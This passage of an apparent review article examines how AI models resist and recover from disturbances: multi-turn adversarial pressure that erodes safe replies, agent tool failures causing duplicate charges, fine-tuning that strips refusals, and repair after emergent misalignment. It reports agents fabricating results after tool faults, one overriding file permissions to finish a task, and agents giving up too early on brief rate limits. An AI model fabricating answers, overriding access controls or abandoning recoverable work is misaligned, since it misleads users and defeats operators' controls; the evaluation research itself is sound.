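| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
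| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Salmani and Lewis also scored the simulated user's messages. These generally became safer as the conversation went on, and after a depth of 30 to 40, around half or more counted as safe for much of the remaining conversation. But the model's replies kept getting less safe. If each reply depended only on the latest message, safer messages should have led to safer replies. Salmani and Lewis therefore suggest that earlier requests and concessions remain in the context and influence later replies.

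Salmani and Lewis do not treat this as proof. A message that looks harmless alone can still serve the harmful goal by referring to something earlier. The judge may also become stricter when it reads a conversation full of hostile messages. Because the simulated user never gives up the goal, the pressure is a sustained disturbance, or press, and the test can't show whether a model would recover after the pressure stopped. They recommend that future evaluations measure recovery after partial compliance.

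Their figures hint that models can return to safe replies after failing. GPT-OSS-20B's safe rate on the medical goal fell from 90% to 46% over five further replies. If no conversation ever returned and safe conversations turned unsafe at a constant rate, that onset rate would be about 13% per reply. After another 45 replies, only about 0.1% of conversations would still be safe, but the observed figure was 28%. Either some conversations returned to safe replies, or some were much less likely to fail than others. The average safe rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because 28% could reflect a minority of conversations that never failed or a large number that switch back and forth. Counting the transitions between safe and unsafe replies in each conversation would give separate onset and return rates, which together determine the long-run share of unsafe turns.

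#### The bounded-drift model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in long conversations levels off instead of growing without limit. They compared Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B, all from 2024, with a reference model, GPT-4.1 (2025). They measured how far each model's next-token probabilities differed from the reference model's using the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart.

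In one task, the models had to rewrite a passage as three formal bullet points within a word limit, while the user asked for a more conversational tone, personal anecdotes and other things that conflicted with those rules. In another, they played customers with a fixed goal in τ-bench, the customer service simulation. Dongre and colleagues model the divergence *D* as

*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise

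A negative slope *b* means that *D* tends to fall after it has been high and rise after it has been low. The predicted average change is zero at *D* = −*a*/*b*, which the paper calls the equilibrium. The paper reports negative slopes throughout and interprets them as a restoring force.

The fitted slopes don't establish that. Suppose that *D* has a fixed average *m* and varies independently from turn to turn, so that nothing carries over. Then *D*ₜ₊₁ is *m* plus noise, and subtracting *D*ₜ gives

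*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *m* − *D*ₜ + noise

The slope is −1 and the equilibrium is *m*, even though there is no displacement to recover from. A gradual return would give a slope between −1 and 0. With a slope of *b* = −0.3, for example, about 30% of the gap would close each turn.

| Rewriting task | Slope | Estimated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with reminders | −1.01 | 15.7 |
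| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reminders | −2.44 | 17.6 |

The slopes for the 70B model are what independent variation would produce. In the fitted equation, each turn multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + *b*, which is −1.44 for the 8B model with reminders. Taken literally, this means the divergence is unstable and would swing from one side of the equilibrium to the other by a larger amount every turn. The conversations lasted only eight turns, so it is more likely that the slopes are imprecise.

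Dongre and colleagues also report that reminding the model of its goal lowers the equilibrium. In the rewriting task, the estimated equilibrium fell for the 8B model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B model. The direct averages from τ-bench are better evidence that reminders help. Divergence fell by 6–12% in all three models, and an AI judge's scores for how well they kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. Recovery after a reminder is assisted recovery, since someone has to notice that a reminder is needed or send reminders on a schedule.

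The bounded-drift model, in which drift levels off, is compatible with the depth-101 results. Salmani and Lewis's models lost most of their safety in the first few replies and declined much more slowly afterwards. But a model can settle at an unacceptable level, such as 15% safe replies. An eight-turn test is also too short to detect the slow decline between depths 11 and 101. Evaluators should report the level at which behaviour settles and compare it with a standard of acceptable conduct, instead of treating the absence of further drift as success.

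### Do models get lost, or just vary more?

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* that when models take a wrong turn in a conversation, "they get lost and do not recover". The 15 models they tested, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were all released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer models may do better.

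One study split 600 instructions, for tasks such as writing code, solving arithmetic problems and summarising documents, into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Models performed on average 39% worse than when they received the full instruction at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message lowered performance by only about 5%, so the rewording of the instructions explains little of the loss.

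Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and divided the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that models in long conversations become much less reliable but only slightly less able.

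Part of this contrast comes from the way they measure it. Four of the six tasks have pass/fail scores of 0 or 100.

| Successes in ten runs | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |

A model could drop from ten successes to two without any loss of aptitude, while a drop from ten to eight would raise unreliability from its minimum to its maximum. On pass/fail tasks, a fall in a previously reliable model's success rate will therefore appear mostly as unreliability. Run-to-run variability does increase, but this is not a separate finding from the lower average.

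There is better evidence that variability builds up over a conversation. When GPT-4o received the full instruction at once, setting the temperature to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When it received the instruction in pieces, its unreliability stayed at around 30 even with the temperature at 0 for both the model and the simulated user. A small difference in an early reply becomes part of the context and can change later replies.

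The main experiment can't measure how often models recover from a wrong answer. Each conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has no more pieces to reveal. A model that answers wrongly at turn two and correctly at turn five counts as a success, just like a model that never went wrong. The experiment also can't measure relapse, because each conversation stops at the first correct answer.

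Another test comes closer to measuring recovery. After giving the model the pieces one by one, the user repeated all of them in a final message and let the model try again.

| Success rate | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one fresh message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 66.5% | 76.6% |

The fresh message is a reference state, and it also shows what a reset would achieve if the user restated everything. For GPT-4o, the recap closed 17.5 points of a 31.8-point gap, a completeness of 55%. For GPT-4o mini, completeness was 47%. The model had all the information in both cases, so the remaining gap of 14 to 18 points is probably caused by the earlier conversation still in the context. Some of the improvement may come from having another attempt, in which case true completeness is lower.

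These results support incomplete recovery, even with help, in two models that are now old, but not the broader claim that models never recover. Laban and colleagues suggest that the models answer too early and then rely too much on their own wrong answers. An evaluator could test this by saving each conversation at the first wrong answer and continuing it many times, both with and without that answer. If both versions succeeded equally often, the wrong answer would have caused no lasting displacement, and the failures would have to come from task difficulty or ordinary variability.

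## Measuring how agents recover when tools fail

An evaluator can save a conversation at its first wrong answer and continue it many times from there. An agent is harder to rewind because its tools change things outside the conversation. After a fault, resetting the context repairs the agent's plan, meaning its record of what it has done and what to try next. The agent must still restore the state of the outside world, such as an account balance or the files in a folder.

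Suppose an agent renews a subscription by charging a customer $1,200. The payment service takes the money, but the network drops the confirmation, so the agent sees a timeout. It would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived. How many times the customer is charged depends on whether the request arrived and what the agent does next.

| Agent's response | Request never arrived | Confirmation lost |
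|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | 1 charge | 2 charges |
| Assume that it worked | 0 charges | 1 charge |
| Look up the payment, then decide | 1 charge | 1 charge |
| Send it again with the same idempotency key | 1 charge | 1 charge |

An *idempotency key* is a label attached to a request. A service that supports these keys ignores a request if it has already processed one with the same label.

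An agent that simply resends the request will get a confirmation and tell the customer that the renewal succeeded. Its plan has recovered and its message is true, but the customer may have paid twice. A grader who reads only the final message will count this as a full recovery.

### Paired runs and the conditional recovery rate

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on lost confirmations. The benchmark has 36 workflows in eight kinds of business software. The main study used 12 of them, including subscription renewals, database changes and alerts to on-call engineers. In every disturbed run, the tool made the requested change and the testing software then dropped the confirmation. Each disturbed run had a control run with the same random seed and no fault.

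Let *C*ᵢ be 1 if the control run in pair *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *F*ᵢ record the same for the run with the fault. The *conditional recovery rate* is

Σ *C*ᵢ*F*ᵢ / Σ *C*ᵢ

The recovery rate is the share of runs with a tool failure that still succeed, counting only tasks the agent completes when no tools fail. A run succeeds if the final state meets the goal with no missing or duplicate effects.

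Of 2,880 control runs, 2,406 succeeded (83.5%). The paired faulted run also succeeded for 1,124 of those, a conditional recovery rate of 46.7%. No faulted run succeeded where its control had failed, so this rate equals the accuracy ratio in Rabanser and colleagues' fault score. The tests differ in that every faulted run here contained exactly one fault, so runs with nothing to recover from don't raise the score.

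The 46.7% pools three recovery methods.

| Method | Conditional recovery | Runs with duplicate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Naive retry (repeat the call up to three times) | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Local journal of past calls | 43.9% | 51.7% |

Keys raised recovery from 40% to 100% on subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% on wire transfers, where the services supported them. They made no difference where services ignored them. Because there were only 12 workflows, the 95% confidence interval for their overall advantage over naive retry is wide, from 0 to 24 percentage points.

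The average also depends heavily on the choice of workflows. Under naive retry, agents always recovered in three workflows, sometimes in three others, and never in five. In the remaining workflow, no control run succeeded. Most of this pattern comes from how each service handles a repeated request. When Sah and colleagues made all 12 services ignore duplicates, conditional recovery in two commercial models rose from 33% to 97% and duplicates disappeared. The same agent could therefore score very differently on a benchmark with a different mix of services, which is a good reason to report each workflow separately.

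The main study used two small, older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The extension tested two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which also often failed to recover from faults. Without a fault, they completed 79% of tasks. With naive retry after a fault, they recovered in only 21% and 22% of cases, respectively, and produced duplicates in 66% and 51% of runs.

Lucky control runs don't explain it either. The extension reran its controls for a separate experiment. Of the 759 naive-retry controls that succeeded the first time, 743 (98%) succeeded again.

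### When the fault strikes

Sah and colleagues also varied when the fault occurred during the tool's operation, using the commercial models and four workflows that change external state in several steps. They added a fourth method, which checks whether a change has happened before repeating it.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before confirmation |
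|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Idempotency keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Local journal | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check before retrying | 77% | 26% | 75% |

If a tool fails before it changes anything, repeating the call is safe and the choice of recovery method hardly matters. If it fails during the change, the work is left half done, and repeating one call can't repair that. Of these cases, checking first rescued only a cloud deployment, where the agent could see that the new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In a Git version-control workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further command. To recover, an agent needs to be able to see the damage and have a permitted way to repair it.

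A test that contains only lost confirmations would favour an agent that never retries, since the change has always gone through. In seven of the 12 main workflows, the check-first method had no way to check whether the change had gone through. It declined to retry there, and it succeeded in every pair whose control run had succeeded. If the same timeout sometimes meant that the request never arrived, declining to retry would leave some payments unmade. Evaluators should include both lost confirmations and lost requests, with identical error messages.

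The benchmark also sorts effects by whether anyone can undo them. An agent can delete a wrongly created Git tag, and a refund compensates for a duplicate charge, but nobody can unsend an alert that woke an engineer. Under naive retry, conditional recovery was 100% for reversible effects, 33% for those that need compensation and 48% for irreversible ones. The 48% averages one workflow that always recovered with one that never did, so it doesn't show that irreversible effects are easier to handle than those that need compensation. The recovery rate weights a duplicate alert and a duplicate charge equally, so irreversible effects need a separate count, especially for anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent.

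### Faults that agents don't notice

A lost confirmation produces an error message, but other faults return something that looks normal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) scored noticing, replanning and recovery separately. The study tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, using three pairs that each had a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family. Three of the four faults gave explicit errors, while the fourth silently altered a returned value, for example by shifting a number by 20–60%. A judge model decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, and a run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

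| Condition | Treated as a problem | Ended in the clean run's state |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 27% | 63% |
| Timeout | 92% | 60% |
| Renamed parameter | 91% | 59% |
| Missing tool | 91% | 40% |
| Silent corruption | 59% | 60% |

Agents reported a problem in 27% of cases where the tool call had worked. After correction for this baseline with Abbott's formula, the net detection rate is about 88% for explicit errors and 44% for silent ones. These figures are estimates, since the judge agreed with a human coder on 86% of a sample.

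The recovery column should be compared with how often two clean runs end in the same state, which was only 63% of the time. The stochastic floor, the rate at which runs differ without any tool failure, was therefore 37%. Compared with this baseline, only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The 40% failure rate under timeouts was nearly all run-to-run variability, but an evaluator who expected clean runs always to match would have attributed it to the timeouts.

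Kraishan points out that silent corruption changed only what the agent read. An agent that reads a false fuel level and repeats it to the user still leaves the environment in the correct state, so the run counts as recovered. This makes silent corruption seem almost harmless in this table. To catch false reports, the evaluator has to check what the agent tells the user as well as the state of the environment.

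Reasoning models noticed 9 percentage points fewer faults than their ordinary counterparts but changed their next action 10 points more often. Recovery rates did not differ detectably between the two groups. A single success rate would not have shown either difference.

Looking at the environment can also help an agent catch its own errors. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) put random faults in the model's weights but did not change its tools. Between 3% and 26% of the runs with malformed tool calls still completed the task, depending on the model. In some of these runs, the agent noticed that its intended change had not happened and sent a corrected call.

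### Fabricated answers

After a tool fault, an agent's report to the user matters most when the agent has failed at the task. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four models on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and compared each final answer with the known correct one.

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
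| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63% | 19% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 68% | 6% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost as many correct answers as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. A user can act on "the data is unavailable", but may copy a confident wrong number straight into a report.

Fabrication rates also varied with the type of fault. Runs ended in fabrication 38% of the time when a tool returned incomplete data and 15% of the time when the operating system refused permission. Another 78% of the permission runs ended in an honest failure. To isolate the effect of the reply's content, Kaynar and colleagues kept the failing call the same and changed only what it returned. The agents fabricated in 35% of runs when the call returned misleading partial data and in 16% when it returned an explicit denial.

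"Fabrication" here includes failing to notice missing data. In one example, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it received only half of the rows, which it added correctly. Telling the agent to be honest won't fix this kind of error. An added instruction never to fabricate lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17% to 14%, but the rate with incomplete data went from 38% to 40%.

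Adding a stronger model to monitor the agent and code to check its answers against the tools' outputs reduced fabrication from 17% to 11% and raised correct answers from 46% to 56%. When the data was incomplete, however, fabrication fell only to 32%. If a tool returns truncated rows and the agent sums them, checking the total against the tool's output won't reveal the error. To detect it, the evaluator needs the true answer from outside the agent's run.

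When Kaynar and colleagues removed the agents' step-by-step reasoning, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer faults, but Kraishan compared separately trained or configured versions within a model family, not the same agents with and without written reasoning. Some reasoning probably helps a given agent, but choosing the reasoning version of a model is not a safeguard in itself.

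### The same error, delivered differently

Agents' responses also depend on how the scaffold passes on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. When the scaffold left a temporary error in the tool's reply, as most scaffolds do, five of six models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. When it removed the failed call and restated the error in the user's message, the same five almost always responded correctly.

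That form has a serious side effect in Llama models. When retrying could not fix an error, Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases if the scaffold left the error in place. It stopped in only 2% when the scaffold removed the failed call and added advice to the user's earlier message, but in 100% when the scaffold kept the failed call and put the same advice in a new turn. The weights were identical throughout, so recovery depended on both the model and its software, as it did in the text loops with different update rules.

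Woo and colleagues then built the last form into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool faults, success after explicit errors rose by 14 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger models. Success did not change measurably on Kraishan's tasks. They suggest that correcting a single step may not change the final state of a long task.

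For temporary errors, the added advice is that repeating the call should succeed. In the payment example, this would encourage a double charge. Woo and colleagues recommend giving such advice only for calls that are safe to repeat.

### When stopping is the right recovery

Random faults make it hard to judge an agent's choices, because an agent that retries blindly will look good if the fault happens to clear, and a sensible agent will look bad if the fault persists. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, avoid this by deciding in advance what an agent can still do in each task after a tool fails.

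| Situation | Correct recovery |
|---|---|
| The original tool still works after temporary faults | Retry |
| The original tool stays blocked, but an equivalent one works | Switch to the substitute |
| Every route to the goal stays blocked | Stop and tell the user |

The test covered seven models on ten sets of tasks. Success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points, although some of the smallest drops could be noise. The test is deliberately harsh, with a 40% chance of a fault on most tool calls. Like other success rates under faults, these figures mix resistance with recovery.

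Chen and colleagues use blocked tasks only in training, where they chose not to reward stopping because agents might learn to give up too early. The existing benchmarks score completion, so an agent that correctly stops gets zero, the same as one that invents a result. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure how well a model recognises that a task is blocked.

That gap matters for safety because an agent with no permitted route left can "finish" only by inventing a result or getting round the restriction, and there is evidence of both. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks in which a data service refused access. Without their added advice, the agent wrote a result file that it must have made up in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the advice, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

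Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on files they could not read, and DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers rose from 10% to 82%. The researchers count this as recovery, which is reasonable if the block was accidental. But if someone set it deliberately, the agent has overridden an access control, and the correct recovery would have been to stop. An evaluator has to specify before the run whether the block is accidental or deliberate.

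Agents can also stop too soon. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) compared recovery advice with a neutral reminder to take another turn. The agents created files and issues in GitLab, a platform for managing code. The advice listed unfinished steps and told the agent to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. With the advice, GPT-4o mini's success rate fell from 66% to 57%. In all 20 matched pairs where the agent succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice, the tool had imposed a rate limit of one or five seconds. The advised agent made no further tool calls and reported that it couldn't finish.

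In later experiments with a revised policy, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude already completed every observed recoverable case, so advice could not improve their results. But these tasks gave the agent the exact text to write, and more open-ended work may leave more room for error. In a separate experiment with the original style of advice, even Sol did worse with advice than with the neutral reminder in 17 of 215 matched pairs, and better in none.

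### A proposed law of recovery

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claimed in January 2026 that one formula predicts how much an agent loses to tool faults. They define *expected recovery regret* as the extra loss compared with the best possible recovery policy π*:

ERR(π) = E[*L*(π) − *L*(π*)]

The loss *L* adds up unresolved failures and token costs over a run, with each later step weighted by a further factor γ = 0.9. Their predictor is an efficiency score,

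ES = RR / (1 + λ*C*)

where RR is the share of runs that succeed, *C* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ = 0.5. The proposed law is

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − γ) = 10(1 − ES)

They tested a baseline and four recovery methods on open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

| Method | ES | Predicted regret | Reported regret | Reported regret minus 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recovery method | 0.312 | 6.88 | 7.17 | 5.30 |
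| ToolBench | 0.504 | 4.96 | 5.02 | 3.15 |
| ToolReflect | 0.577 | 4.23 | 4.31 | 2.44 |
| CRITIC | 0.661 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 1.58 |
| FORTIFY | 0.814 | 1.86 | 1.87 | 0 |

Predicted and reported regret agree to within 5%. The best possible policy is unknown, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the tested method with the lowest loss. That method should have a regret of zero, but the lowest value they report is 1.87. Unless the comparison included a better method that the table omits, the reported values don't follow the stated definition. The last column subtracts 1.87 from each reported value. Compared with these adjusted values, the law overestimates regret by 1.6 to 1.9 throughout.

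The theory doesn't determine the factor of 10 either, because the derivation contains an unknown constant, which Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb into the normalisation. It supports at most a proportional relationship. Efficiency and regret are almost guaranteed to be related anyway, since both come from failures and costs in the same runs. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that measuring every method against the same reference could account for part of the close fit, and that they haven't tested the models companies deploy.

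The results support the narrower claim that methods that succeeded more often at lower cost also had less regret, and that the differences between methods were roughly proportional to differences in ES. This may be useful for ranking recovery methods, but it doesn't measure recovery in the sense used here, because RR combines resistance with recovery, as Rabanser and colleagues' fault score does.

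### Scoring the environment

These studies use "recovery" for different outcomes, so their percentages aren't comparable.

| Study | When a run counts as recovered |
|---|---|
| Sah and colleagues | The final state meets the goal with no missing or duplicate effects |
| Kraishan | The final state matches the same model's clean run |
| Kaynar and colleagues | The final answer is correct |
| Gupta | The right files and issues exist, with a separate score that also requires the prescribed steps and a valid report |

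The final answer can mislead in both directions. A customer may pay twice although the agent reports success, while in Gupta's main comparison 318 runs produced the right files and issues but failed the full requirements, all of them for lack of a valid final report. The following procedure scores the environment first:

1. Save the starting state of the environment. For each task, write down the required effects, the forbidden ones, and whether the correct recovery is to retry, switch or stop.
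2. Run the task at least twice without a fault. Use the first run to decide whether the agent can do the task, and the second to measure how often success repeats by chance.
3. Restore the starting state and inject one fault. Log whether the request reached the tool and whether it took effect, and set aside runs in which the fault never occurred. Include faults before, during and after the change, with identical error messages where a real service would give them.
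4. When the run ends, read the database, files or payment ledger directly. Count missing, duplicate and forbidden effects. Check the log of changes as well as the final state, because a double charge followed by a refund leaves the right balance.
5. Only then read the agent's final message, and mark it as true or false against the recorded state and the known correct answer. An honest report of failure is a correct recovery if the task was impossible and a failed one if a route remained.
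6. Report the conditional recovery rate separately for each type and timing of fault. For tasks that the fault made impossible, report the share of runs in which the agent stopped and said so. Give irreversible effects and false reports their own counts.

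## Measuring resistance and recovery when a model's weights are changed

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model on a new and usually small set of examples. It proceeds in *training steps*, each of which adjusts the model's weights once using a batch of examples. Every later conversation starts from the changed model. A new chat clears the context and a backup restores deleted files, but neither undoes the changes to the weights.

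Fine-tuning is a pulse disturbance because it stops, but the weights don't return to their earlier values on their own. A model may return to safe replies unaided during a conversation, whereas a model with damaged weights recovers only if someone trains it again or reloads an earlier copy. Reloading works well for a developer who kept a copy, but it discards anything useful the model has learned since, and it can't fix copies that other people have downloaded and altered. Recovery by further training depends on the training data as well as the model.

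### Elasticity

Developers first *pretrain* a model to predict huge amounts of text, then *align* it, using far fewer examples, to make it helpful and safe. In *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024, later published at ACL 2025), Ji, Wang and colleagues argue that further training tends to pull models back towards their pretrained behaviour. They call this *elasticity* and divide it into *resistance* and *rebound*. They define resistance as the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original distribution of outputs, and rebound as the tendency of more deeply aligned models to return to that distribution faster under reverse training, such as training on unsafe replies.

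The theory starts from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code spends −log₂ *p* bits on a text that the model gives probability *p*, so a model that predicts text better can also compress it further. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and larger datasets have more influence on what it learns. Suppose it learns from a large pretraining set *D*₁, a smaller alignment set *D*₂ and a very small new set *D*₃. As *D*₃ grows, the model's fit to both older sets changes, but the fit to the alignment set changes faster, by a factor of roughly

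*k* = |*D*₁| / |*D*₂|

If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger than the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment set worsens about 10,000 times faster than its fit to the pretraining set. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the stiffer spring, which represents the larger dataset, stretches less.

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, but developers train on them in sequence, and the latest data can have an influence far out of proportion to its size. The argument makes rebound plausible but doesn't establish how many steps it will take.

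To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive checkpoints while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on three datasets. They then trained later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones (backwards) and earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones (forwards). Training backwards gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). They conclude that models move back towards pretraining more easily than away from it. Part of the gap may arise because earlier checkpoints generate more predictable text, which would lower the training loss even without any resistance. Subtracting each text's loss under the checkpoint that generated it would remove this effect.

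To test rebound, researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe replies or positive reviews started the second stage with better scores, which then fell faster. A steeper fall alone doesn't show a faster return in Pimm's sense, because a model that starts further from equilibrium loses more points per step even if it closes the same fraction of the gap. But these models also ended up with worse scores than the others, which couldn't happen if all the models returned to the same equilibrium at the same constant rate. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

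### What later work adds

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found a similar rebound in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, but with two differences. The models returned rapidly to their baseline however long the first stage of training lasted, so the depth of alignment mattered less than Ji and colleagues suggest. The effect also worked in the other direction, since a few steps on benign data removed most of the misbehaviour from models first trained on harmful advice.

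Their theory splits the change in the share of safe replies, *S*, into a rebound force *R* and a driving force *F* from the new data. In the simplest case, where a reply is one token and training on one reply doesn't affect the others,

Δ*S* ∝ *S*(1 − *S*)(*R* + *F*)

*R* = −*S* Σ*a*ᵢ² + (1 − *S*) Σ*u*ᵢ²

*F* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the probability of reply *i* among the model's safe replies, *u*ᵢ its probability among the unsafe ones, and *p*ᵢ its share of the new training data. Suppose that 90% of replies are safe and that the unsafe ones are spread evenly over ten wordings. If the safe replies are all the same refusal, *R* is −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten wordings, *R* is −0.08. A model that has learned a single stock refusal should therefore lose its safety much more easily. If the new data exactly matches what the model already writes, *R* and *F* cancel and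 nothing changes, so the rebound force doesn't move the weights by itself.

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction with four sets of safe replies, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers in ten styles. The models started at the same safety rate, but those trained on less varied replies lost safety faster, even when the second stage of training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. This fits the theory, but they couldn't measure the forces directly in models of this size.

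Some fine-tuning examples cause more drift than others. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on different selections of 3,000 harmless examples. Training on the examples with the largest gradients (the strongest pushes on the weights) raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 18.4%, while training on examples with gradients near the median raised it only to 5.8%. The model trained on the large-gradient examples also ended up closer to the pretrained distribution. Bach and colleagues see this as evidence for elasticity, but they don't report how far the aligned model was from the pretrained model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether either fine-tuned model moved back towards the pretrained one.

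### Recovery to a bad state

The rebound Ji and colleagues describe counts as recovery only if the pretrained model is the reference state. Suppose a pretrained model responds safely to 60% of harmful requests, alignment raises this to 95%, and 200 training steps on unsafe data bring it back to 60%. This is complete recovery relative to the pretrained model, but relative to the aligned model it is a loss of 35 percentage points and indicates poor resistance.

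| Earlier training | Later training | State the model returns to | Is a fast return desirable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies | Unsafe replies | Less safe baseline | No |
| Harmful advice | Correct advice | Aligned baseline | Yes |
| Safe replies, then unsafe ones | Safe replies again | Safe behaviour | Yes |
| Harmful advice, then correct advice | Harmful advice again | Misaligned behaviour | No |

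A model can recover to a bad state as well as a good one, so an evaluator who reports that a model "recovers in 200 steps" should name the reference state and the data used to return the model to it.

### Repair after emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse it. After 35 steps of fine-tuning on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers to 44 test prompts were misaligned. After 35 steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were.

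The paper gives the amount of secure code as 120 samples in one place and 200 in another, while 35 steps with four examples each would use 140. The repair used little data by any of these counts, but it was incomplete on some measures. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated data mainly suppresses the spread of misbehaviour to other topics, while data from the original topic does more to reverse the training itself.

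In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report an even smaller repair for models that had stopped refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned three open models on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs, then trained them for ten passes on one refusal selected from 256 candidates.

| Attack success rate | Original | After harmful training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
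| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

All three models ended up with lower rates than they started with. That could be an improvement, or the models could now be refusing too much. Their scores on database queries and general knowledge barely changed in related tests, but the harm gap would be a better check.

Repair also depends on the data used. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), models trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Training them for 107 more steps on 1,712 examples of correct answers to the original bad-advice questions lowered the rate to 2.4%. The same number of steps and examples of general chat data, with answers of similar length, lowered it only to 14.9%.

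Other studies disagree on how closely the repair has to match the damage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired each of 12 sources of misalignment with each of 12 sets of aligned data and found low misalignment after most repairs, whatever the source. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), one repair task reduced misalignment from two sources but not from bad medical advice, which had not damaged the model's ability at that task. Different repair methods may explain part of the disagreement, because the second study trained models on particular skills rather than on aligned answers.

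### Whether the repair lasts

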